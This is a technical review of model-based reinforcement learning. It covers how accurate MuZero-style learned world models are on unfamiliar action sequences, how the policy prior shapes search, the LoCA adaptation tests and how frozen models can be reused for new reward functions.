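In work that first appeared in 2023, He and colleagues tested MuZero's models on other policies and in searches without the policy prior. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft, and 20 on Breakout (though the appendix lists ten random seeds for Breakout). The Breakout agents ran on EfficientZero's code with EfficientZero's additions switched off, so their models are reward-only models trained with MuZero's original loss.

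To measure a model's error, they encode a real state $s_t$ once, roll the model forward through $h$ chosen actions, and compare the predicted rewards $\hat r$ with the rewards $r$ that the environment pays for the same actions:

$$\text{error} = \left|\,\sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} \;-\; \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\,\right|$$

This calculation doesn't use the value head. In the corridor, "right, right" from cell 1 earns 0.9 and the faulty model predicts 0.9, so the error is zero. The model also predicts 0.9 for "toggle, right", but the agent ends up in cell 2 with no reward, so the error is 0.9. To evaluate a policy, He and colleagues average the signed differences over its action sequences before taking the absolute value, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel.

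They first tested the easiest case, the policy that had collected the training data. Errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily up to the longest horizon tested, which was the number of steps the model was unrolled for in training (ten in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). So the models were not exactly value equivalent even for the agent's own behaviour.

Next they tested every possible action sequence of eight steps in Cart Pole and four steps in the other two environments. Cart Pole has two actions and the others have four, so there were 256 sequences from each state. They ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to take them. Less likely sequences had larger errors in all three environments and at every stage of training. The pattern seemed to get stronger as training went on, possibly because the policy became more deterministic, and a more deterministic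 agent collects fewer examples of other action sequences.

Many of those 256 sequences are ones no sensible agent would take, so He and colleagues also tested better policies. They saved each agent at several points in training and used the model from one point to evaluate the policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy saved at the same point. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later policies. This is a problem for planning because the search has no basis for choosing a better policy if the model doesn't predict that it will earn more reward. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too short for policies to earn different rewards. Over 50 steps, errors were much larger in all three environments and the effect was clearer.

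In the same comparison, late models were less accurate for early policies than for their own, although those early policies had once supplied the training data. The Cart Pole and Lunar Lander agents stored only their latest 500 games, so later training may have overwritten what the models learned from earlier ones.

### Searching without the policy prior

He and colleagues then tested planning. They ran Monte Carlo tree search with either the learned model or the true dynamics, and with either the policy prior or a uniform prior. To focus on the model, they removed the value head from the search. MuZero uses that head to estimate the value of a new node, but their version instead took random actions inside the model and added up the predicted rewards.

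| Search with the learned model | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| uniform prior | works partly, well below the true dynamics | fails | fails |
| policy prior | beats the prior alone, given enough simulations | beats the prior alone, given enough simulations | improves with more simulations but doesn't beat the prior alone |

In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, search improved on the policy prior much more with the true dynamics than with the learned model, so model errors were limiting planning. Removing the prior also generally hurt performance more with the learned model than with the true dynamics, and extra simulations did not quickly make up for the loss.

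The random continuations make this a hard test. He and colleagues let searches run up to 16 steps ahead in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout, but unrolled the models for only 10, 10 and 5 steps during training. Cart Pole, the only environment where search without the prior worked, is also where search went the least beyond the training horizon. The other two failures may therefore be due as much to long rollouts as to unfamiliar actions. MuZero's normal search, which uses its value head, beat the policy prior in Breakout, so the value head may account for much of the benefit there.

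The policy prior protects the search from the model's errors by controlling how soon each action is tried. MuZero rescales its value estimates to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the best action so far leads an untried one by 0.5 on that scale. Under the exploration bonus given earlier, the untried action gets its first visit after about five simulations if its prior is 0.25, but only after about 1,600 if its prior is 0.01. A search of 50 simulations would never try the action with the lower prior, so the model's errors about its result couldn't affect the search. (During training, MuZero adds random noise to the prior, but only at the root.) Because the policy head learns to match the agent's behaviour, the actions with high priors are also those on which the model has been trained most.

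He et al. checked this in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps. With the policy prior, the search stayed closer to the agent's usual actions than with a uniform prior, and the model's predictions along the simulated paths were more accurate. The prior only saves time in AlphaZero, which has the true rules, but in MuZero it also keeps the search away from places where the model is unreliable. But it also means the search will rarely discover that a neglected action is good. He et al. suggest that MuZero's model may contribute mainly by giving the agent a more powerful way to represent values and policies, and much less by finding new policies.

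### What planning adds after training

If the policy prior is already good, planning may add little. Hamrick and colleagues measured planning's contribution in 2020 on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, 9x9 Go and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They removed deep search from different parts of MuZero and scored the results on a scale where 0 is an untrained policy and 100 is the full agent.

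| Where the agent uses deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| nowhere | 46.7 |
| choosing actions during training | 66.7 |
| computing training targets | 68.5 |
| both of these | 90.3 |
| both, and choosing actions after training | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search comes during training, when it provides better targets and more useful experience. Without search at test time, agents still scored between 88 and 100 in six of the eight tasks. They scored 56 in 9x9 Go and 33 in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a double pendulum upright. In most tasks, the agent learned about as good a policy when training used a very shallow search tree, and even in Go and Sokoban, searching two steps ahead gave reasonable results.

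Hamrick and colleagues then changed the planner of fully trained agents. Raising the search to 625 simulations lowered the median score by 4.7 points, a drop they suggest may reflect compounding errors in the model. Replacing the learned dynamics with the real simulator raised the score by only about 2 points. This small gain doesn't mean that the learned dynamics were nearly perfect, because even a perfect model may have little room to help in a task where the policy alone already scores close to the full agent.

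The most drastic change was switching to breadth-first search, which ignores the policy prior, expands every action in turn and picks the one with the highest value found. Performance collapsed with any amount of search, even with the real simulator, where the value head is the only learned component that the planner relies on. Errors in the learned dynamics therefore can't fully explain the collapse, and Hamrick and colleagues conclude that the value head is unreliable for actions the policy rarely takes.

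Their breadth-first search also increased the effect of such errors by taking the maximum of the values it found, whereas MuZero averages them. Suppose five positions are each worth 0.5 and the value head estimates 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The average is 0.58, but the maximum is 0.9, so a single overestimate determines the move. Search without the prior still failed in two environments when He and colleagues removed the value head, and it also failed when Hamrick and colleagues removed the learned dynamics.

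A further experiment changed the environment slightly. Agents learned Minipacman, a small maze game, on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then played in new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which performance dropped sharply. Searching with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes, but scores levelled off far below those of agents trained on the new kind of maze. At 3,125 simulations, scores began to fall even with the simulator, because the policy and value heads had not adapted to the new mazes.

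Hamrick and colleagues trained their variant with a reconstruction loss on five of the tasks. Final scores hardly changed, but agents began improving sooner in every task except Humanoid, where the agent controls a simulated human body. The largest difference was in Acrobot, where an agent that used search only to compute training targets earned no reward without reconstruction but began to earn some with it. Hamrick and colleagues attribute the failure to compounding errors in a poor model. Reward is also rare in Acrobot, so a model trained only on reward has little to learn from until the agent succeeds, while a model that reconstructs observations can learn from every step.

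They tested this variant only with the standard search, not with breadth-first search or larger budgets. The result therefore doesn't show whether reconstruction would make a model safer to use with an unfamiliar planner. He et al. suspect that it might, at least when data are scarce, because richer training signals could help a model generalise.

### Newer planners on TD-MPC2 and Dreamer

Nobody seems to have repeated the full set of tests from He and colleagues on EfficientZero, TD-MPC2 or Dreamer, but work from 2025 and 2026 covers some of the tests. All three models also train on self-prediction or reconstruction, so they are not reward-only models.

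TD-MPC2 depends on planning at test time much more than MuZero did in most of Hamrick and colleagues' tasks. Its planner samples 512 three-step action sequences with guidance from a learned policy, and scores each by its predicted rewards plus the value of its final state. It repeats this six times, sampling closer to the best sequences each time. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports that much of TD-MPC2's performance comes from this planning, and that its policy network performs worse than the planner in difficult environments. This also hurts the planner, because the value network it uses to score final states learns the value of the weaker policy.

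In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) replaced the planner in trained models with one that takes five action sequences from the policy and improves each by one step of gradient ascent through the world model. The new planner therefore calls the model 15 times per move instead of 9,216. On control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, TD-MPC2 averaged 657 with its own planner, 433 with the new one and 367 with the policy alone. On models from *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, whose policy learns to imitate the planner, the new planner's mean score across 24 tasks was 20.5% higher than the original's. The trained models could be used with a different planner, but that planner needed a good policy to start from.

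Spieler and Behnke also tested these stronger models without the policy prior. They started the planner from 512 random sequences and allowed it five steps of gradient ascent to compensate.

| Task | Policy alone | Planner with prior | Planner without prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot Swingup | 564 | 596 | 554 |
| Humanoid Run | 458 | 531 | 7 |
| Button Press (success rate) | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
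| Reach | 2,117 | 4,348 | 842 |

These are averages over three seeds, and one complete failure in three runs would give Button Press's mean of 0.67 and standard deviation of 0.47. The contrast between Acrobot and Humanoid is far too large to be noise. But a humanoid has 21 joint controls and an acrobot has one motor, so random action sequences will almost never come close to a running movement, and the planner might fail even with a perfect model. The contrast therefore doesn't show that the Humanoid model is wrong about unusual actions. Running the same planner with the true dynamics, as He and colleagues did, would settle this, but Spieler and Behnke report no such comparison.

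Recent work also supports Hamrick and colleagues' warning about values. In *Beyond Policy Alignment*, Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026) made a TD-MPC planner penalise final states on which several value networks disagree. They also changed how the agent learns its values and policy, without changing the world model's architecture. Average return rose from 98 to 387 on one difficult balancing task and from 199 to 466 on a hurdle task, though results varied widely between seeds and were mixed on other tasks. They also cite experiments by Palenicek and colleagues in which the gains from longer lookahead diminished even with perfect dynamics.

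In *Second Thoughts*, Tran and Yu (2026) compared planned actions with the learned policy's own choice from the same simulator state, using Dreamer-type models. They sampled 500 decisions from each of 18 saved agents on robot manipulation tasks. The plan did better about a third of the time, with ties counted as failures. Their remedy is to accept a plan only if its predicted advantage is more than twice the spread of the model's predicted returns across repeated predictions for the policy's own action sequence.

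In a separate test, Tran and Yu let the agent continue for 50 steps from 1,800 saved states. Where the policy alone would have failed, plans that passed this check rescued 4.2% of cases, against 2.4% for unchecked planning. Where the policy would have succeeded, checked planning kept 98.3% of the successes and unchecked planning kept 95.8%. Like MuZero's policy prior, the check keeps the agent near its usual behaviour unless the model predicts a clear gain. It can't correct an error that the model makes in every rollout. Even among the plans with the largest predicted advantage, only 42% did better than the policy.

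### Three causes of failure

A model can mispredict an unfamiliar plan for at least three reasons, which have different remedies. In the corridor with the passage, "left" from cell 2 leads to cell 5 when the lamp is on and to cell 1 when it is off.

- Missing information. If the encoder merges lit and dark states, the model can't predict the result of "left, right, right" from cell 2. The sequence earns 0.81 when the lamp is dark and nothing when it is lit, and no amount of practice will tell the model which applies.
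- Too little data. If the latent state records the lamp but the agent has never gone left from cell 2, the dynamics have had no chance to learn where that leads. More varied experience would fix this.
- Compounding error. If each imagined step has a 98% chance of being right and one mistake spoils the rest, the model is still on course after ten steps 82% of the time, but after 50 steps only 36% of the time.

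In He and colleagues' results on the agent's own policy, errors grew with the horizon where data were plentiful. This seems to show compounding, but their measure adds up rewards, so it would also grow if every predicted reward were off by the same small amount. A missing variable that matters only several steps later could produce the same growth.

The comparison between common and rare action sequences is more informative because it uses sequences of the same length from the same starting state. A longer horizon therefore can't explain the difference, although errors may compound faster along unfamiliar paths. The most likely explanation is a lack of data on rare sequences, but the encoder may also have dropped details that matter only after actions the agent never takes. Comparing the learned model with the true dynamics doesn't separate these explanations, because it replaces the encoder,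 the latent dynamics and the reward head all at once.

Freezing the encoder and retraining the dynamics and reward head on random actions could show whether the errors come from the encoder or from those two components. If the errors disappeared, the latent state must already have contained the needed information. If they remained, but the same networks could learn the task from the true state, the encoder would probably be the cause. Encoding the real observation again at every step would show how much of the remaining error comes from prediction errors that build up over successive steps.

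Ms. Pacman provides the clearest example of missing information. Hamrick and colleagues' agent more than doubled its score in that game when it planned with the real simulator and 625 simulations. The simulator tracks when the ghosts will stop being edible, which the agent can't infer from its four input frames. Training on reward did not remove this information, because it was never in the input. The simulator's better dynamics may also account for some of the gain.

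Some errors may also persist even with better data and shorter rollouts. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) show that MuZero's loss and related losses, as normally used, do not always lead to the correct model and value function, and they propose corrections.

Estimates of a model's uncertainty may not identify the cause either. A common method trains several dynamics networks and treats disagreement between them as a sign of too little data. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased Dreams* that Dreamer's long imagined rollouts drift toward familiar regions of the latent space. The networks' predictions then become more alike while moving further from the real environment. A low uncertainty estimate at the end of a rollout may therefore mean only that the rollout has drifted back to situations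 common in the training data.

None of these tests can detect that a model has lost a variable that does not affect the reward of any action sequence, such as the lamp in the original corridor. The measure used by He and colleagues gives the model the actions in advance, so it would not detect that a model ignores the lamp, even if the policy responds to the lamp.

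## Changing the reward after training

Changing the reward after training can reveal lost information that tests with the old reward miss, because the new reward can depend on a variable that never affected the old one. The transition kernel stays the same, so an agent should be able to keep what its model has learned about the environment and replace only the parts that concern the goal. This depends on the kept parts containing the information the new reward needs.

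### How to reuse a model

The procedure has four steps.

1. Freeze the encoder and the latent dynamics, so that no further training changes them.
2. Attach a new reward predictor. This can be a small network fitted to examples of the new reward. If someone already knows the reward function, they can supply it directly, but a rule about the lamp takes the lamp's state as its input, so they also need a decoder or probe that reads the lamp from the latent state.
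3. Discard the old value function and policy. The old value head would give imagined paths credit for progress toward the old goal, and the old policy prior would guide the search toward old habits.
4. Plan again, either by search or by training a new value function and policy on imagined sequences.

MuZero is awkward to divide this way because its dynamics function outputs both the reward and the next latent state. The new agent has to keep the latent state and ignore the reward. TD-MPC2 is easier to divide because, as *Reinforcement Learning* lists them, its encoder, latent dynamics and reward are separate functions. The frozen part may be wrong in either case. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that MuZero's training has no explicit target for the transition kernel.

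Suppose an agent trained to reach the middle of the five-cell corridor is given the goal "lamp on", which has a reward of 1 for each lit step. If its encoder merges lit and dark states, the procedure fails at step 2. When the lamp is lit in half of the examples, the new predictor can do no better than predict 0.5 everywhere, however many examples it gets. With a discount factor of 0.9, every endless plan that avoids the middle cell has the same predicted value, $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5$. The planner therefore can't identify the best plan, which is to light the lamp if necessary and leave it on, and which earns 10.

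Other faults appear only at later steps. The table assumes that the new reward predictor reads the latent state in which a step ends.

| Fault | New goal | Predictor on encoded states | Predictor on imagined states | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| encoder merges lit and dark | lamp on | fails | fails | fails |
| encoder records the lamp, but the dynamics ignore toggling | lamp on | works | fails after "toggle" | fails |
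| encoder merges lit and dark, and the lamp opens a passage from cell 2 to cell 5 | reach cell 5 | works | fails after "left" from cell 2 | fails from cell 2 |
| model is correct, but the agent keeps its old policy prior | either | works | works | may fail |

In the third row, the reward depends only on the cell, which the encoder records, so the new predictor looks perfect until the agent has to plan a route. Low error on encoded states therefore doesn't show that the model supports the new goal.

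Like a probe, a new predictor fitted only to encoded states may make wrong predictions from imagined states that contain the right information in another form. One remedy is to encode an observation, roll the frozen model forward through the actions the agent took, and fit the predictor to the resulting states too. This doesn't help with actions the agent seldom took, for which He and colleagues found MuZero's model least accurate.

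### The LoCA test

*The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of how agents respond when the reward changes in a single place. LoCA stands for "local change adaptation". The test is based on experiments that neuroscientists use to tell habitual behaviour from planning in animals and people. The environment has two end states, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. T1 lies inside a zone that the agent can enter but not leave.

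| Phase | Reward at T1 | Reward at T2 | Where training episodes start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | throughout the environment |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | only in the zone around T1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | throughout the environment |

In phase 1 the agent learns the environment and the original rewards. In phase 2 it can discover that T1 now gives a reward of 1, but it can't visit T2 or practise the route to T2. If it has a good model and plans with it, it should still change its behaviour almost everywhere. If it doesn't, phase 3 measures how much extra training it needs.

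One local change to the reward is enough to alter the best action in most states. In a grid version with a discount factor of 0.97, a reward loses half its value after about 23 steps. In phase 1, the agent should therefore go to T1 unless T1 is at least 23 steps farther than T2. After the change, it should go to T2 unless T2 is at least 23 steps farther than T1.

Van Seijen and colleagues pause training at intervals in phase 3, start the agent midway between the end states, and record the fraction $f_i$ of episodes in which it reaches T2 within a time limit. The LoCA regret is

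$$\text{regret} = \sum_i (1 - f_i)\,\Delta_{\text{train}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{train}}$ is the number of training steps between tests. An agent that never reaches T2 during the first 1,000 steps and always does afterwards has a regret of about 1,000. An agent that has already adapted in phase 2 has a regret of zero.

In the grid, an agent that learned a table of transitions and rewards and planned thoroughly with it had no regret. It still had none when the researchers added an irrelevant random variable, which multiplied the number of states by five. Sarsa, a standard method that learns Q-values without a model, had a regret of about 14,900.

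### MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2

Van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car in which T1 is the top of the hill and T2 is the bottom, where the car has to come almost to rest. They varied how many steps they unrolled the model during training and how much noise the search added to the policy prior at its root. The middle column of the table gives the regret of agents that learned the phase 3 task without the first two phases.

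| Agent | Regret without phases 1 and 2 | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | 12,550 | 7,300 |
| MuZero, best setting (3 steps, noise 0.2) | 15,210 | 2,240 |
| MuZero, 5 steps, noise 0.2 | 12,160 | 2,460 |
| MuZero, 5 steps, noise 0.1 | 14,450 | 6,120 |

At its best setting, MuZero gained much more from the earlier phases than Sarsa did, so something it had learned carried over to the new reward. But it still needed further training, even though the task had only two state variables. Increasing the search from 50 to 100 simulations made little difference, and with noise of 0.6 or more, MuZero no longer converged to the correct policy.

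Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, test the agent during phase 2, starting from states throughout the environment. They call it adaptive only if it gets close to the best possible return in both of the first two phases. They object to measuring adaptation in phase 3 because the agent is by then gathering experience everywhere, and many techniques unrelated to planning can speed up its learning.

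They applied this version to DreamerV2 and PlaNet, an earlier relative of Dreamer that plans by comparing action sequences and has no value function. Both received 64-by-64 colour images of Reacher, the two-jointed arm, with two targets in opposite corners. An episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the agent received the reward on every step its fingertip was on a target. DreamerV2 trained for 1 million steps in phase 1 and 500,000 in phase 2, while PlaNet trained for 300,000 steps in phase 1 and 250,000 in phase 2.

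Neither agent adapted in phase 2. Wan and colleagues tried several settings for each. Some agents kept all their stored experience, while others replaced it with 50 random episodes at the start of each phase. Among agents that kept their experience, no setting earned more than 80% of the best possible return, even in phase 3. DreamerV2 was still going to the wrong target after much longer training.

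### Interference and forgetting

Wan and colleagues traced the Reacher failures to the reward predictions. Both agents learn from a replay buffer, which stores past experience and supplies random samples for training. If the buffer still contains visits to T1 from phase 1, the model trains on two different rewards for the same place. Suppose a share $p$ of the stored visits carry the old reward of 4 and the rest carry the new reward of 1. A predictor that minimises squared error will then predict

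$$4p + (1-p) = 1 + 3p$$

The prediction for T1 stays above T2's reward of 2 until fewer than a third of the stored visits are old. In later experiments from *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023), DreamerV2 with a large buffer predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1 at the end of phase 2. By this formula, that would mean half the stored visits were old. A planner that relies on this prediction will keep going to T1, however accurate its dynamics model is.

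Clearing the buffer causes the opposite problem. The agent can only collect new experience near T1, so the model learns the right reward there but forgets the rewards elsewhere. With a small buffer, DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 1 at T1 but had completely forgotten the reward at T2. Wan and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, and they call the earlier problem interference. A larger buffer reduces forgetting but worsens interference, so changing the buffer's size doesn't solve both.

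### Failing LoCA with the information intact

An agent can fail LoCA even if its model contains all the information it needs. Wan and colleagues show this in the grid with two simple agents that learned the same kind of model, a table of one-step transitions and rewards. At each step, one agent used its table to update the value of a randomly chosen state, while the other updated only the value of its current state. Only the first adapted in phase 2. The second agent's table still covered the route to T2, but the agent never recalculated the values of states outside the zone around T1.

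Wan and colleagues believe that a similar problem partly explains MuZero's result. MuZero's value targets depend on stored search results. During phase 2, the results for states outside the zone still reflect the old reward, so replaying them trains the value head on the old goal again. The search can't easily correct this because driving from the middle of the Mountain Car test to either end state takes 80 to 120 steps. A search of 50 simulations adds at most 50 nodes, so it can look at most 50 steps ahead, and it relies on the outdated value head to estimate the value of anything later.

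In other cases the model itself is inadequate. A third agent in the grid learned to predict where it would be two steps after an action, assuming that it followed its usual policy on the second step. That policy went to T1, so the model predicted that a step toward T2 would be followed by a step back, and this agent failed too. In van Seijen and colleagues' earlier experiment, the regret rose from 1,680 with a one-step model to 24,870 with a two-step model and 34,770 with a five-step model. They suggest that MuZero's dependence on its current policy might hurt it in a similar way. The LoCA score alone can't distinguish this fault from out-of-date values.

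LoCA also requires more of the agent than the reuse procedure does. The agent gets no signal that the reward has changed, and it must relearn one reward while preserving the other. In the reuse procedure, a researcher freezes the dynamics, discards the old values and supplies examples of the new reward from wherever they are needed. A model that fails LoCA could therefore still support the new reward.

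### Repairing the reward model

Two repairs show that the Reacher agents could represent what they needed. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues changed the replay buffer so that a new sample replaces the oldest sample from nearby states instead of the oldest sample overall. New samples from around T1 then replace old ones from around T1, and samples from the rest of the environment stay in the buffer. To decide which states are nearby, the agent first explores at random and trains a network to give similar vectors to states one action apart, then keeps the network fixed.

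PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn from sequences, so their version of the buffer keeps the recorded sequences but deletes the out-of-date rewards. The model can keep learning dynamics from the old experience, which is still correct because the environment's rules haven't changed. With this buffer, both agents came close to the best possible return in phase 2, and DreamerV2 predicted about 1 at T1.

A modified version of a simpler agent, deep Dyna-Q, adapted on Mountain Car with about 30,000 stored samples, whereas the ordinary version failed with 4.5 million. On a grid of images with only 256 states, the ordinary version with a large buffer did well for a while in phase 2, then declined as new samples from around T1 replaced those from elsewhere. So the same agent can seem to have or lack the necessary knowledge depending on when researchers test it.

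The second repair divides the model instead of the buffer. In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024), the agent groups states by their rewards and keeps a separate reward head for each group. In every run it formed three groups, one for T1, one for T2 and one for everything else. When a classifier detects rewards that don't fit what the agent has seen before, the agent discards the old samples for the affected group. It then freezes the encoder, network body and decoder, and retrains only that group's reward head. Finally, it updates its value function on transitions generated by the whole model.

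This closely follows the reuse procedure. PlaNet and Dreamer agents with separate heads came close to the best possible return on Reacher in phase 2, so the frozen parts must have contained enough information about the route to T2. These agents also adapted faster than agents with the modified buffer, and their memory use and running time were about the same as for the ordinary agents.

However, these models have a decoder, so they learned to reconstruct the images as well as predict reward. The new goal also requires little information from the encoder. T1 and T2 had different rewards in phase 1, so even training on reward alone would favor a latent state that distinguishes them. An agent could pass this test with a latent state that omitted the lamp. Alver and colleagues also made the rewards noisy and the zone around T1 slippery in phase 2, with similar results. But the slippery floor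 hardly affects which target is better from outside the zone, so an agent can still plan well using frozen dynamics that don't account for it.

All of these tasks are small. In Reacher, the agent needs about 25 actions to reach a target, and Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues warn that longer tasks might also need a better planner. But their results and those of Alver and colleagues show that the failures in 2022 were at least partly due to how the agents updated their reward predictions, and not to a lack of information in the latent state.

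### Predicting rewards or maximising them

LoCA changes the reward of a place that already mattered. A different line of work asks how the choice of what to merge affects later tasks in which rewards, transitions and best actions may all change. Lehnert, Littman and Frank (2020), in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*, compare two kinds of state abstraction. A reward-maximising abstraction keeps enough information to choose good actions. A reward-predictive abstraction $\phi$ keeps enough to predict the expected rewards of any sequence of actions:

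$$\mathbb{E}[R_1,\dots,R_t \mid s, a_1,\dots,a_t] = \mathbb{E}[R_1,\dots,R_t \mid \phi(s), a_1,\dots,a_t]$$

Their first example is a grid of three rows and three columns, with a reward for entering the right-hand column from the middle one. A reward-predictive abstraction merges the rows and keeps the three columns separate. A reward-maximising one can merge all nine cells, because moving right is always a best action. If the reward then moves to another column, an agent that knows its column can work out a new policy, but one with a single merged state can't tell whether to go left or right.

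They also tested all 21,147 ways of dividing nine states into classes, called abstractions. They scored each abstraction on one task, either by the reward that the resulting policy earned or by how accurately the abstraction predicted sequences of rewards. They then planned in other tasks with the best 5% by each score. The abstractions chosen for predicting rewards earned more on average than those chosen for earning reward in three-column grids, in 100 random environments with a shared hidden structure, and in grids where walls and rewards moved. In the last set, where every cell's position matters, the advantage shrank when the abstraction could have only three classes.

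In another simulation, the agent faced 20 tasks in sequence, each built from one of two hidden abstractions. With the predictive score, the agent identified both and needed no others. With the maximising score, it could also earn the best possible reward, but only by storing more abstractions. It ended with at least four or five, and under some settings it stored a new one for almost every task.

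The agents in these simulations had access to the full rules of each task. In a further test, they had to learn by trial and error in five 10-by-10 mazes, where each state included an irrelevant variable. This variable was a light that switched on and off at random in some mazes and a colour that appeared in half of the maze in others. The agent with predictive abstractions learned the last three mazes faster because it reused what it had learned about the irrelevant variables in the first two. The agent with maximising abstractions, which merged states with nearly equal Q-values, reused an abstraction only in the third maze, which was identical to the first.

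A simulated guitar task gave a similar result. Agents learned one scale, then had to play another. An agent that reused an abstraction treating different positions for the same note as equivalent learned the second scale within ten episodes. An agent that reused successor features, which predict the future situations a particular policy will lead to, had not learned it by then.

These results favour training a model to predict rewards for many action sequences over training it only to choose good actions. MuZero does some of both, since it predicts values and policies as well as rewards along the sequences it has played. However, Lehnert and colleagues transferred only the abstraction. Their agents were given or learned new transitions and rewards for each task, so the simulations don't test whether frozen dynamics would have worked.

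The light in the mazes never affected the goal, so the agent learned faster by ignoring it. The same abstraction would have failed if a later maze had rewarded the agent for standing in the light. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes such a case. An agent learns to open a combination lock in which one of the three dials doesn't matter, so a reward-predictive abstraction can reduce 125 states to 25. This speeds up learning on another lock where the same dial is irrelevant, but the agent can't reuse the abstraction unchanged on a lock where that dial matters. An abstraction that predicts only values fails on both new locks, since each has a different optimal policy.

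In the corridor, the reward-predictive abstraction drops the lamp, just as bisimulation does. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds abstractions from predictions of outcomes that tasks share, and proves that these abstractions preserve optimal behaviour in a particular class of environments. A designer could include the lamp as one of those outcomes, but would have to anticipate that a later task might need it. Merging more states creates more opportunities for transfer but reduces performance.

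### Tests with frozen dynamics

The obvious experiment is to train MuZero or TD-MPC2 on one reward, freeze its encoder and dynamics, attach a new reward predictor and plan for the new reward. No published test of this kind has turned up, though one may exist. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have carried out parts of the procedure, but on models that didn't learn from reward alone.

*JEPA-TTT* (2026) first trains LeWM, the self-predicting model from earlier experiments, on 3,000 episodes for each of four tasks, collected without using any task's reward. It then fits a reward head on separate episodes. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) pretrains a model to predict video from past frames and actions, then adapts it to predict rewards and actions for several tasks. Finally, it adds a value head and improves the policy through reinforcement learning on imagined sequences. Both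 papers show that developers can add a reward after a model has learned how the environment behaves. But both first train the model on the observations or on vectors computed from them, so neither shows what information a model trained for reward would have retained.

*Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals* (2025) instead keeps the reward predictor frozen and trains a small network to correct the dynamics, so that a model from a simulator fits the real environment. The agent needs no reward data from the real environment. Separating the two parts works here because the corrected dynamics are meant to produce the same latent states as the encoder, which the old reward predictor can already use. A new reward predictor on frozen dynamics would also need the encoded and imagined states to match.

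*Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (2023) moves trained weights between MuZero and a Q-learning agent with a similar design. It transfers MuZero's encoder and prior heads to the Q-learning agent, but not its dynamics. In the other direction, MuZero's dynamics start from scratch, so neither transfer tests whether trained dynamics can be used with a new reward.

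The extraction experiments in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* don't test this either, because their planner used a model that P-learning built outside the agents.

A direct test could use an environment with a visible lamp that the agent can switch on and off without affecting the training reward. A researcher would train plain MuZero there, freeze its encoder and dynamics, and try two new goals, one that depends only on variables that mattered for the old reward and one that depends on the lamp. The same random exploration would supply examples of both rewards, so that a lack of data about the lamp couldn't explain a difference in performance between the goals. For comparison, the researcher would repeat the procedure with an untrained encoder, with a model trained with a reconstruction loss, and with the true state.

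If plain MuZero succeeded only at the first goal, while the model with reconstruction succeeded at both, the likely cause would be that reward training had left out the lamp. Testing the new reward predictor on encoded and imagined states would then help show whether the fault was in the encoder or the dynamics. TD-MPC2 also has a self-prediction loss, as *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so the researcher would have to train it with and without that loss.

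## Training models for goals not known in advance

A designer who doesn't know what goals a world model will later serve can make its loss cover more of the environment by adding reconstruction, self-prediction, extra rewards or successor features. The designer can also collect experience from more of the environment through exploration without reward. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) list ten goals for agents that never stop learning, including acquiring knowledge before any reward makes it useful. They know of no published evaluation in which one agent achieves all ten.

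| Addition to training | What the model has to keep | What it can still lose |
|---|---|---|
| reconstruction | whatever accounts for much of the error in the observation | small details, and variables that strong distractors crowd out |
| self-prediction | whatever the encoder records and the dynamics can predict | anything the encoder leaves out every time |
| more rewards | variables that affect at least one of the rewards | variables that affect none of them |
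| successor features | future totals of chosen features under stored policies | other features, and routes that depart from the stored policies |
| exploration without reward | nothing more by itself | whatever the loss ignores |

### Successor features and exploration

Extra rewards raise the supervision rank, but they help with a later goal only if one of them depends on a variable which that goal needs. Successor features take this idea further. The designer chooses a list of features $\phi$ and assumes that every future reward will be a weighted sum of them, $r = \phi \cdot w$. The agent then learns the expected discounted total of each feature under a policy $\pi$:

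$$\psi_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\phi_0 + \gamma\,\phi_1 + \gamma^2\phi_2 + \dots \mid s, a\right], \qquad Q_\pi(s,a) = \psi_\pi(s,a)\cdot w$$

A new goal changes only the weights $w$, so the agent gets its new Q-values by multiplication, without further learning.

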